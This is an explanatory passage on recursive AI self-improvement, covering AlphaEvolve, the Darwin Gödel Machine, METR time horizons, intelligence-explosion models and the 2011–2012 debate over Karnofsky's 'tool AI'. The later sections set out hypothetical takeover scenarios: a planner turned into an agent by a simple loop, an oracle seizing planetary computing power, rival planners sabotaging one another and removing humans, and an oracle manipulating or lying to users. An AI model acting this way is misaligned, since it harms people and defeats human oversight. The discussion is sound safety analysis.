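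Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computers. A rule it found for assigning jobs to machines in data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, and it sped up one frequently used calculation in Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the calculation had taken up only about a twentieth of the training time, so making it infinitely fast would have saved about 5%.

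A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed many more uses. AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. In two days it found better rules for choosing which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had taken people months. It also improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which cut mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30%. Mathematicians can check a new algorithm, but the only evidence for the savings in Google's data centres is the company's own report.

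People still do much of the work. Google DeepMind says it could set up most of the mathematical experiments with AlphaEvolve within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using the system refined their goals and scoring over many months. They often discovered what they had failed to specify only after seeing the first results. AlphaEvolve searches for a program that scores well, so a person has to notice when a high-scoring program is not a good answer.

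### An agent that edits itself: the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues applied evolutionary search to the coding agent itself. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, is named after the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. In practice nobody can prove this for most changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and tests the result.

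It keeps an archive of agents, which begins with the simple two-tool agent. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Software picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. Software tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

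After 80 cycles, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. To save money, Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on at most 200 of the SWE-bench tasks. They thought SWE-bench was probably in the models' training data and that Polyglot was less likely to be.

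Each change was modest. The original agent could only view or replace whole files, while its descendants could view a range of lines and replace a single passage. Later agents tried a task several times and used a model to pick the best attempt. Any programmer could have written these features, but their benefits accumulated, which gives some support to the idea that a program could improve itself through a series of local changes.

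Two comparison runs tested whether self-modification helped. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so the editor never improved, and scores rose at first and then levelled off. In the other, the system kept only its latest version instead of an archive, so a bad change held back every version after it. The archive let the full system return to agents that had looked unpromising. Twice in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, a new agent scored worse than its parent but still led to better ones.

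The improvements also carried over to another model. The run on SWE-bench used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Zhang and colleagues switched to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

This is still a long way from seed AI. The system improves the tools and procedures around the language model but doesn't change the model itself, which holds nearly all of the agent's programming knowledge. It also can't change the rules for choosing parents and keeping descendants. Eurisko, too, did well for a while before it stopped. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the system would have kept improving in a longer one.

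Later systems loosen some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well all its descendants perform. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites another system, Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be edited.

### Measuring the length of a task

A benchmark score gives the share of tasks a system solves, but not how large those tasks are. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures size by the time a skilled person needs. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer:

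*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *k* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as *t* grows, and *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take people four hours. The model itself may need only a few minutes.

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new time-horizon estimates based on more tasks than before. The estimates were about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR corrected its calculation in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. On the January figures, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, predicts that growth will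 slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of companies' spending on computing.

METR then ran out of hard tasks. It gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that any value above 16 hours is unreliable with the current tasks. This is because most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A model that solves almost every task fails too rarely for the curve to show where its success rate drops to one half. The figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound and can't show whether growth has sped up or slowed down.

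The horizon is also a poor guide to performance on work without a clear test of success. The builders in *AgentSWE*, for example, could have passed every case they were shown and still delivered something their client could not use.

### Specialists against generalists

All these systems do narrow work, but the models inside them are much broader. If narrow systems are the natural way to get powerful AI, a model specialised for programming should be the best programmer. OpenAI had an unusual chance to test this in 2024.

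OpenAI built o1-ioi, a specialised version of o1, to compete in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Engineers gave it extra reinforcement learning on programming problems and designed a procedure for choosing its answers. The procedure divided each problem into its subtasks and generated 10,000 solutions for each subtask. It then grouped the solutions that gave the same outputs on invented inputs, ranked the groups and submitted the best 50 solutions.

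| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 points, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | Not reported |
| o1 with extra coding training | 1807 | Not reported |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

Specialisation raised o1's rating by more than 500 points, and most of the gain came from the procedure that people had designed. But o3 then easily beat the specialised system, o1-ioi, without using that procedure. At the olympiad, o1-ioi finished in the middle of the field. o3 attempted the same problems afterwards and scored above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. It tended to check a fast program against a slow one, which replaced part of the procedure that engineers had designed by hand.

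The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation, because o3 also had much more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi. OpenAI did not build a specialised version of o3, which might have done better still. The result does show that a general improvement can overtake a large amount of expert work on a specialised system within months.

Ficek and colleagues prepared Nemotron-3-Ultra, Nvidia's largest model in the series, for the 2026 olympiad and ran it while the students were competing. It used up to 760 Nvidia processors and scored 535.4 points out of 600, while the best student scored 498.27. The olympiad did not supervise the run. The team later ran its standard procedure, without the adjustments made for this contest, five times on the same problems. Those runs scored between 495 and 545.8 points and averaged 521.7, so the adjustments may have added nothing.

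Training on contest problems helped more, but less than switching to a better general model would have. On the 2025 problems, with one attempt each, this training raised Nemotron-3-Ultra's score from 45.5% to 50.7%, or to 59.4% when the worked solutions came from GLM-5.2, a general open model. GLM-5.2 scored 66% without this training.

Specialisation helps small models much more than large ones. It raised Nemotron-3-Nano's score from 21.7% to 48.5%, above that of the unspecialised Ultra, which has about 18 times as many parameters. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) found the same among models of one to three billion parameters. A model specialised in code solved 132 problems of a standard benchmark at the first attempt, while the best combination of general models solved 102 after three rounds of corrections. A company that wants cheap, fast code completion has good reason to use a specialist.

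### Whether a programmer needs to know anything else

Hall thought that a programmer needs to know about the world, so a model trained only on code should do badly. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested part of this by training models of up to 3.8 billion parameters. They trained 117 on code alone, 117 on a mixture with 30% ordinary text and 117 on a mixture with 70%. They compared models that had seen the same amount of code, so the text was always extra training data. The text helped small models and models trained on little code, but it began to hurt performance as the models and the supply of code grew.

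Luo and colleagues measured only how well a model predicts the next piece of code, so their result is weaker evidence against Hall than it looks. Predicting code in a finished program is different from working out what a customer wants. *Comparing the Pre-trained Models of Source Code by Re-pre-training* (2026) reports results for several coding tasks separately. Training on ordinary language made models worse at completing code but better at summarising it in words, and the results were mixed for writing code from a description.

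Luo and colleagues also found that a shortage of data would hinder training very large models only on code. At the largest compute budget they tested, a code model did best with about 150 tokens of training data per parameter, compared with the usual 20 for ordinary text. At that ratio, a model with 500 billion parameters would need 75 trillion tokens of code, but their whole training set held 0.9 trillion. Developers of the largest models would therefore have to include other text even if training on code alone were better.

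Some kinds of training text seem to help models more than others. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) compared 52 open models whose training data is known. The part of a model's error that more data can remove shrinks roughly as *D*^−β, where *D* is the amount of data. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, β was 0.45 for a full mixture of data and 0.18 once code was removed. Ten times as much data would therefore cut that part of the error by about 65% with code and 34% without it.

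Mathematical text was associated with even faster improvement on programming problems than code was, while books and encyclopedias were associated with slower improvement. These patterns across existing models don't prove that one kind of text causes the gain, but they suggest that short programming problems draw more on mathematical reasoning than on facts about the world. Hall's hospital scheduler is a different kind of program. Solving a HumanEval problem requires no knowledge of nurses, so a test made of such short puzzles can't show whether he was right about the scheduler.

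Yudkowsky was probably wrong that a machine able to program could do everything else. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested coding agents in simulated businesses, where they had to write code to get a result in a complicated system. It concluded that they do not yet generalise to complex business workflows. Programming ability has advanced ahead of other abilities, as he expected, but in models with very broad training.

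Among the most capable models, better general models have so far tended to outperform specialised ones at programming, contrary to the expectation that the strongest programming model would be a specialist. Specialised models do better when a model has to be small, and a developer can usually improve a given model by specialising it.

General models can also produce narrow tools. AlphaEvolve's rule for data centres is a short program that engineers can read and debug, and it runs without a language model. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), general models wrote solvers for SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, with each solver specialised for a particular kind of formula. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did this consistently, while smaller and open models took longer and failed more often.

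## Whether automating software research is enough to transform the world

AlphaEvolve cut the training time of Gemini, the model it runs on, by 1%. This is a small example of a feedback loop in which better software does more research, which yields better software. If each round made the next one quicker, a system that only improved AI programs could become enormously powerful within months. How far this would go depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find and on what research needs besides software. Even then, other people would have to put the results to use before the world changed much.

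### How fast the loop would run

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what happens once AI can do all the work of AI researchers, assuming the supply of computer chips then stays fixed. It explains the feedback loop with a toy model in which progress consists of writing papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and every two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs.

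Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so the second doubling takes more papers than the first. If it takes six, the two AIs need three months. If the third doubling takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, and progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up.

Forethought measures this with *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software "doubles" when the same chips can do twice as much research, either because each AI needs half the computing power or because it does better work.

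Call the level of software *S* and the total effort so far *R*. By definition, *S* grows in proportion to *R*^*r*, so *R* must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) for *S* to double. The next doubling multiplies *R* by the same factor again, so it takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. However, the software now works twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes this many times as long as the last:

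2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much work as the one before and takes 0.71 times as long. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much work and takes 1.35 times as long. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 30 days.

| *r* | 2nd doubling | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40 days | 54 | 73 | 98 | 296 days |
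| 1 | 30 days | 30 | 30 | 30 | 150 days |
| 2 | 21 days | 15 | 11 | 7.5 | 84 days |

With *r* at 2, the formula predicts that software would double infinitely many times within about 102 days. But *r* would have to fall as software approached the limits of what the chips can do. Even with *r* at 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in ten months before slowing further. Forethought thinks this might be similar to how much the best AI now improves in a year from software, chips and spending combined.

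### Where the estimates of *r* come from

Nobody has run this loop without people in it, so Forethought estimates *r* from human research. Most of its figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch compared how fast a field's algorithms gained efficiency with how fast its number of researchers grew.

| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
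| Image recognition | 1.4 (likely range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure is Forethought's own estimate and the least reliable. It compares the median algorithm for large problems, which improved by 28% a year, with the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates, which grew by about 7%. Most programmers never work on such algorithms, so their numbers are a poor measure of the effort that went into improving the algorithms. Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of the fields Epoch analysed, and reports that preliminary work by Epoch suggests a value at least as high for language models.

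These figures cover only efficiency. Forethought allows for *r* to be up to twice as high because of improvements that work alongside better training, such as better tools around a model. It allows for another doubling because some advances let AI do new things instead of doing old ones more efficiently. Its best guess for *r* is then between 1 and 4. Both adjustments are judgements, and without them the image recognition figure would be only modestly above the threshold of 1.

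### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips as well as software. The supply of computing power grew quickly during the years Epoch studied, so some of the progress credited to researchers in the estimates may have come from larger and more numerous experiments. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers would no longer get this boost.

Forethought accepts much of this objection and lowers its best guess to between 0.5 and 2. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2 it takes 0.71 times as long. The estimate is therefore compatible with both progress that soon slows and explosively accelerating progress.

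More efficient software gets more from the same chips by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. Small experiments can also sometimes replace large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. A huge number of automated researchers could also check every experiment for bugs before running it and stop it as soon as the answer was clear.

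But small experiments may miss some of the best ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Hans Gundlach and others that found pretraining algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models and only 1.5 for small ones. If the best new methods work only at large scale, further discoveries would eventually be useless without more chips. However, researchers had little reason to look for methods suited to small computers while they expected to get bigger ones. An AI with a fixed supply of chips might look for such methods and find them.

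Training also takes time, often several months for the largest models. Forethought replies that AI companies could use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. A 30-fold gain, for example, could make training three times as fast and leave the remaining factor of ten for a larger model. If every run were shorter than the last, training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

### Why the loop does not yet sustain itself

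Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, show why it might not. Even fully automated research can slow down if ideas become hard enough to find. They ask when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs, and find that three numbers multiplied together must exceed 1:

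- the return to research, which plays the same part as *r*
- how much research effort increases when AI models become more capable
- how much more capable models become when algorithms improve.

They set the first number to 1 because the efficiency of algorithms and the main inputs to research have both been roughly tripling each year. For the other two, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Doubling the computing power used in training raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms does the same. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points then have to double research effort, which is about 15% more effort for each point.

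Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point.

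The conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. If it were 2, the top of Forethought's range, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the estimate of 9% would exceed it. At 0.5, the threshold would be about 31%. The 9% is also an average over a year or more in which AI became much more useful. If productivity had risen only 1.2 times over the first ten points, each of the last six would have raised it by more than 20%.

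Cunningham and colleagues do think the loop is getting stronger. They cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power spent running its own coding models grew 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the company's median researcher used about $600 of AI a day by late August 2026, up from almost nothing in February. Both figures measure how much researchers use AI, not how much more they discover.

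The speed of progress alone would not show whether AI self-improvement has become self-reinforcing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that progress can be rapid without being self-reinforcing, and that it can become self-reinforcing before anyone sees it accelerate.

### The work that stays slow

The formula for *r* assumes that twice as much software does twice as much research. That isn't true if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on programming and analysis and 20 on waiting for models to train. If AI does the programming and analysis ten times as fast, they take 8 days and the whole project takes 28, which is about 3.6 times as fast. If AI does them instantly, the project still takes 20 days, which is only five times as fast.

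Work that can't be sped up can stop an explosion even when *r* is high. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software currently doubles about every six months. If a fifth of the work could never go faster, each doubling would take at least about 36 days. Once research reached its top speed, each doubling would take 2^(1/*r*) times as long as the last, because the amount of work would keep growing while the pace stayed the same. With *r* at 2, each doubling would then take 41% longer than the last, rather than 29% less time as it would without the speed limit.

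The slow part might shrink, though. If AI researchers learned to get the same information from half as much training, the 20 days would become 10 and the limit would rise from five times to ten times. AI companies would have a strong reason to work on this part once it was delaying everything else.

Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts". AI might make one part of training extremely efficient, but the gain would fade as the other parts came to use most of the computing power. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A calculation that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

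Some evidence suggests that today's agents quickly run out of easy improvements. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, METR estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 worth of work on each 1% gain in speed, though it called the figure very uncertain. METR then let six AI models try to improve an already highly optimised version. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that quickly picks the apples within its reach but can't reach higher ones by working longer. A better model might find improvements that today's agents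 can't, so their plateau does not show where later agents will stop.

### One fast machine or many small discoveries

Yudkowsky argued about self-improving AI with Robin Hanson, an economist, on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Hanson thought that progress comes from many small innovations, which people and firms make and then share, sell or copy. He expected an AI that improved itself to be one contributor among many, and to gain more from everyone else's discoveries than from its own. Yudkowsky thought that a single project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

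In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tries to state the disagreement more exactly. He begins with the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron could split an atom and release more neutrons. The average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to is called *k*, and the reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. He then describes three possible results of using intelligence to produce more intelligence.

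In the first case, *k* is well below 1. For example, the improvement from an amount of work *w* might grow only as log *w*. With 1,000 units of work, the AI would gain 6.908 units. Adding those to the original work would raise the gain only to 6.915, and repeating the step would hardly change it, so millions of brilliant machines would achieve little more than one.

In the second, *k* is slightly above 1. Yudkowsky roughly attributes this view to Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed it. The world economy has grown exponentially for decades while clever people reinvested what they learned. Machines would gradually join this process and speed it up, until the economy doubled every year or even every month. No single machine would be responsible for the change.

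In the third, which Yudkowsky defends, *k* is far above 1. He argues that people have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computers to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could improve the machinery that does its thinking. He also points out that evolution did not take ever longer to improve human intelligence. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and it is indirect evidence at best, since natural selection and engineering produce improvements in very different ways.

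The reactor also shows why the time between rounds matters. The Chicago pile had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because a few of its neutrons came out late. Without that delay, the same *k* would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that could rewrite itself in an afternoon would improve much faster than one that needed new chip factories for each improvement, even if each round brought the same gain.

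Recent AI research looks more like Hanson's picture in that individual improvements are often small. The NanoGPT speedrun became 33 times as fast through 82 separate improvements, averaging about 4% each. But an AI that could make thousands of such improvements would not need a great insight to make large gains.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that when organisations share their improvements, AI research as a whole can start to accelerate itself even if no organisation could do so alone. So even if Hanson is right about where innovations come from, progress could still explode across the whole industry. His argument is a much stronger reason to doubt that one machine would leave everyone else behind than to doubt that an explosion could happen.

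### What has to follow outside software

The loop needs only the abilities that improve AI programs. Cunningham and colleagues call these "narrow" capabilities, as opposed to the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate while broad ones do not. This resembles Yudkowsky's idea of a machine that is excellent at programming and poor at most other things, but the model also implies that such a machine could improve for a long time without changing much outside its own field.

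They consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, because AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer. They imagine AI solving old problems in mathematics, or finding new materials through computational chemistry, while progress in messier work remains slow. A narrow system might still discover something that makes AI better at everything, such as a way to learn from very few examples.

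Physical work is another obstacle. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, the AI learns to predict the structures of proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories, and uses the proteins they make to build microscopic factories. AlphaFold, a narrow system, has since become very good at the first step, but no one has built the factories. Yudkowsky could reply that his AI would be clever enough to manage the later steps, which AlphaFold was never meant to do, but a large advance in software still left most of the plan undone.

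The wider economy also affects the loop, because AI companies need money and electricity for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. They also note that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

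Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument for slow change in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. In a set of slides about the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into four stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can go. Researchers invent a method, such as language models. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Early users learn what to do with them, and finally people and organisations change how they work.

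Prospect magazine reports two of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples. Hospital systems for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, often failed when doctors used them on real patients. Self-driving cars took longer than expected because roads produce so many unusual situations. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone can see the harm the delay causes. They conclude that self-improving AI would not remove such obstacles, because the obstacles lie outside the AI.

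They also distinguish giving people access to a technology from getting them to use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. But they also report that use rose dramatically after GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. This partly counts against their argument, because a software change removed a barrier that had looked like human habit.

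*AI 2027*, a scenario by several forecasters, assumes a much faster transition in which AI systems automate AI research. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it, was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor said so little about self-improvement. *AI is not normal technology*, another reply, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Slow adoption of today's chatbots is weak evidence of how people would respond to a system that could do nearly all of a scientist's work.

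A more specific reply is that AI research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or airports to adopt AI. The companies that build AI also use it, and they can put a new model to work the day they finish training it. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies this as a basic difference between *AI 2027*, in which superintelligence emerges inside a laboratory, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect progress to depend on real-world experience. If *AI 2027* is right about this, slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent AI from becoming extremely capable. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

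Their argument is stronger about what happens after that. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four to find the compound and six for trials and approval. If AI found the compound instantly, patients would still wait six years. But the delay does not limit how many drugs arrive. If AI found 20 times as many good compounds, and hospitals could test them all at once, patients would get 20 times as many new drugs after six years. The limit would then be the number of trials hospitals could run, and governments and drug companies would have a strong reason to increase that number.

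## Systems that search data and report to a human

A program that finds a promising drug and leaves the trials to people is a tool, however capable it is. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky argued that even an AGI could work this way. It would search a huge body of data for the best plan, show the plan to a person and stop. He called it the "Google Maps AGI", after the route planner he used as his example of a tool.

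AI researchers use the word "oracle" for a system that only answers questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes oracles from genies, which carry out commands, and from sovereigns, which have an open-ended mandate to act in the world. Karnofsky's planner is an oracle that only answers questions about what somebody should do to reach a goal.

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) argued over the idea in a phone call and about six weeks of emails. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. Karnofsky was assessing the Singularity Institute for his charity evaluator, GiveWell, and Tallinn defended the institute's work. The institute was studying how to give an AGI goals that would be good for people, a property it called Friendliness. If the first AGI had no goals, much of that work might be useless.

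### The planner, function by function

Karnofsky sketched his planner in a few lines of pseudocode. The same procedure looks like this in Python:

```
def advise(request, data, actions):
    score = understand(request)
    best = None
    best_score = float("-inf")
    for action in actions:
        outcome = predict(action, data)
        if score(outcome) > best_score:
            best = action
            best_score = score(outcome)
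    report(best)
```

`understand` turns the request into a scoring rule. If a town asks how to reduce road deaths, outcomes with fewer deaths score higher. `predict` uses a fixed collection of data to estimate each action's outcome. It might predict nine deaths a year if the town does nothing, six with a lower speed limit and four with new roundabouts. The loop keeps the highest-scoring action so far, and `report` shows the final choice to the user.

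Suppose the list of actions also includes closing every road. The program predicts no deaths from this plan and ranks it first. The mayor can see that the plan is absurd, add a requirement that people can still get to work, and run the program again. An agent with the same scoring rule might have closed the roads. Karnofsky therefore thought that the well-known danger of badly worded wishes applied to machines that bring about outcomes, not to machines that report.

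Karnofsky held that `predict` was the only part that had to do something neither people nor computers could already do. People can understand a request, and any computer can compare two scores. The report would work like a route map, breaking the plan into parts and showing predictions for different dates and assumptions. But nobody can predict what an arbitrary action will do to the world. Karnofsky imagined that researchers would work out how the human brain turns data into predictions, then run the same method on faster hardware with far more data. He used arithmetic as a precedent, since computers overtook human calculators almost overnight once people knew how to program it, without rewriting their own code.

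Such a planner would resemble a human mind in its central method and range of competence, but it would not act in the world or have motives.

### Tallinn's objections

When Karnofsky asked which function worried him, Tallinn named `predict`. But he also thought that a trivial "master" program could turn the whole planner into an agent. If `advise` returns its answer instead of displaying it, three lines are enough:

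```
while True:
    action = advise(goal, latest_data(), actions)
    carry_out(action)
```

On each pass, the program requests the best action, carries it out, and starts again with fresh data. Tallinn imagined a program like this querying which data packets to send over the internet to remove oxygen from the atmosphere.

Karnofsky agreed that the extension was probably easy, though he doubted that a program limited to sending packets could achieve as much as a well-funded person. He expected people to wait until they were very confident it was safe before connecting the planner to anything that could act. Nothing in the planner's design enforces this, and commercial pressure has since pushed companies to be less cautious.

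The owner could also ask the planner how to improve its own code, which Tallinn thought would be the easiest gain available. Karnofsky answered that an owner would first ask for weapons or cures, and that a planner able to write a better AGI would already be powerful enough to supply them. He also doubted that the planner could improve `predict` much, because evolution had tested the human method against the real world for millions of years and the planner couldn't repeat those tests. Tallinn replied that evolution had selected for spreading genes rather than for thinking well, and had worked with very unsuitable materials. Karnofsky eventually gave both possibilities a substantial probability.

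Tallinn then asked what would happen if several groups had planners. Each group would be under pressure to sabotage the others, improve its own planner's predictions and reduce the time the planner spent waiting for a person's next instruction, which could be cut to zero only by removing the person. Karnofsky agreed that the pressure would exist but thought it would matter little, because the first reckless owner would probably use a planner to win before anyone else caught up. Both thought a planner would be very dangerous in the hands of a bad user.

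Tallinn and Karnofsky disagreed most sharply over whether prediction is harmless in itself. Tallinn asked what would stop the planner, if given an extremely hard mathematical question, from turning the whole planet into computing hardware to find the answer. He thought that an oracle might have an implicit goal, such as making its answers true, and that its parts might pursue goals of their own. Karnofsky replied that considering an action means estimating its consequences without performing it, which people do all the time. He saw `predict` as a formula applied to data, like other complicated formulas that computers already calculate. Tallinn called the function "a rug" under which Karnofsky had swept every potential problem.

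Whether Tallinn's question needs an answer depends largely on how `predict` works. A weather model runs a set calculation and stops, so it can't seek more computing power. The question does need an answer if `predict` has to decide for itself what to investigate next and has the means to do it.

Tallinn also suspected that the planner seemed safe only because Karnofsky was picturing something narrow, either below human level in a crucial skill such as programming or limited to one subject. Karnofsky denied that it had to be narrow, and Tallinn agreed to treat it as a full AGI. Tallinn then estimated a probability of less than 10%, and probably less than 1%, that the first AGI would be a planner of this kind, have no side effects and never help anyone build a different kind of AGI. Karnofsky thought an AGI would probably take this form if one appeared suddenly, but he considered it more likely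 that people working with narrow AI would make the institute's research obsolete before any AGI existed.

### The critique of 2012

Karnofsky took the argument further in a public critique of the Singularity Institute. He thought the institute's plan was extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of disaster at more than 90% once a Friendly AGI was free to reshape the world, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked its goals and found no mistake. He reasoned that its builders would be betting everything on a complicated, untested theory.

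Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two programs that make the same calculation from fixed data and differ only in the last step. The agent performs the best action, while the tool shows it to the user, along with its likely intermediate results and other actions that scored well. Programmers can build a tool instead of an agent wherever they can separate the calculation from the last step. Karnofsky's intuition was that intelligence always allows this separation, since a mind has to consider and score possible actions before it performs one, but he said he was not highly confident.

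The oracles that the institute had discussed were agents that people had either trapped in a box or carefully designed to want to give helpful answers. Karnofsky's tool doesn't want anything, so it may misinterpret a question and rank a bad plan first, but it has no reason to trick anybody.

Karnofsky also answered some of the earlier worries more fully. A tool could help improve itself for a set number of rounds, and the process would then stop and leave a new tool. If the tool needed more data, it could report what it needed and why, then wait. In a race between rivals, a programmer greedy enough to release an untested agent would be unlikely to slow down to install Friendly goals, so he thought the sensible precaution was security against such people.

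### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied later in 2012. He allowed that a planning oracle might turn out to be the best design. But he objected that Karnofsky had described it in English, which makes showing someone a plan sound simple, when writing a program to do it is hard.

He counted four abilities the planner needs that nobody knew how to build: understanding what the user wants, modeling the world, finding good plans and explaining them. Karnofsky had treated only the model of the world as a major obstacle.

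Explaining a plan is harder than displaying a route. When Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an oracle recommended a DNA sequence whose protein would cure cancer, the user couldn't verify by reasoning alone that the protein would fold as promised. People can sometimes test a plan they don't understand, for example by making the protein and trying it on cells. Testing works poorly for a plan they can try only once, or whose harm takes years to appear.

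A programmer might therefore require the planner to make its user understand. But the planner would then be choosing its words for their effect on a person, which is a kind of action. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells the patient that death is certain and near, and the patient dies by suicide. This makes the forecast true and meets the request, since the disease is gone at no cost. A program that chose its words only to bring about good outcomes might instead lie when a lie would help.

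The output of Karnofsky's tool need not be worded this way, since the tool is instructed to show a calculation rather than produce a belief. But nobody can read billions of lines of calculation, so some rule has to determine what the user sees, and Karnofsky had not specified that rule.

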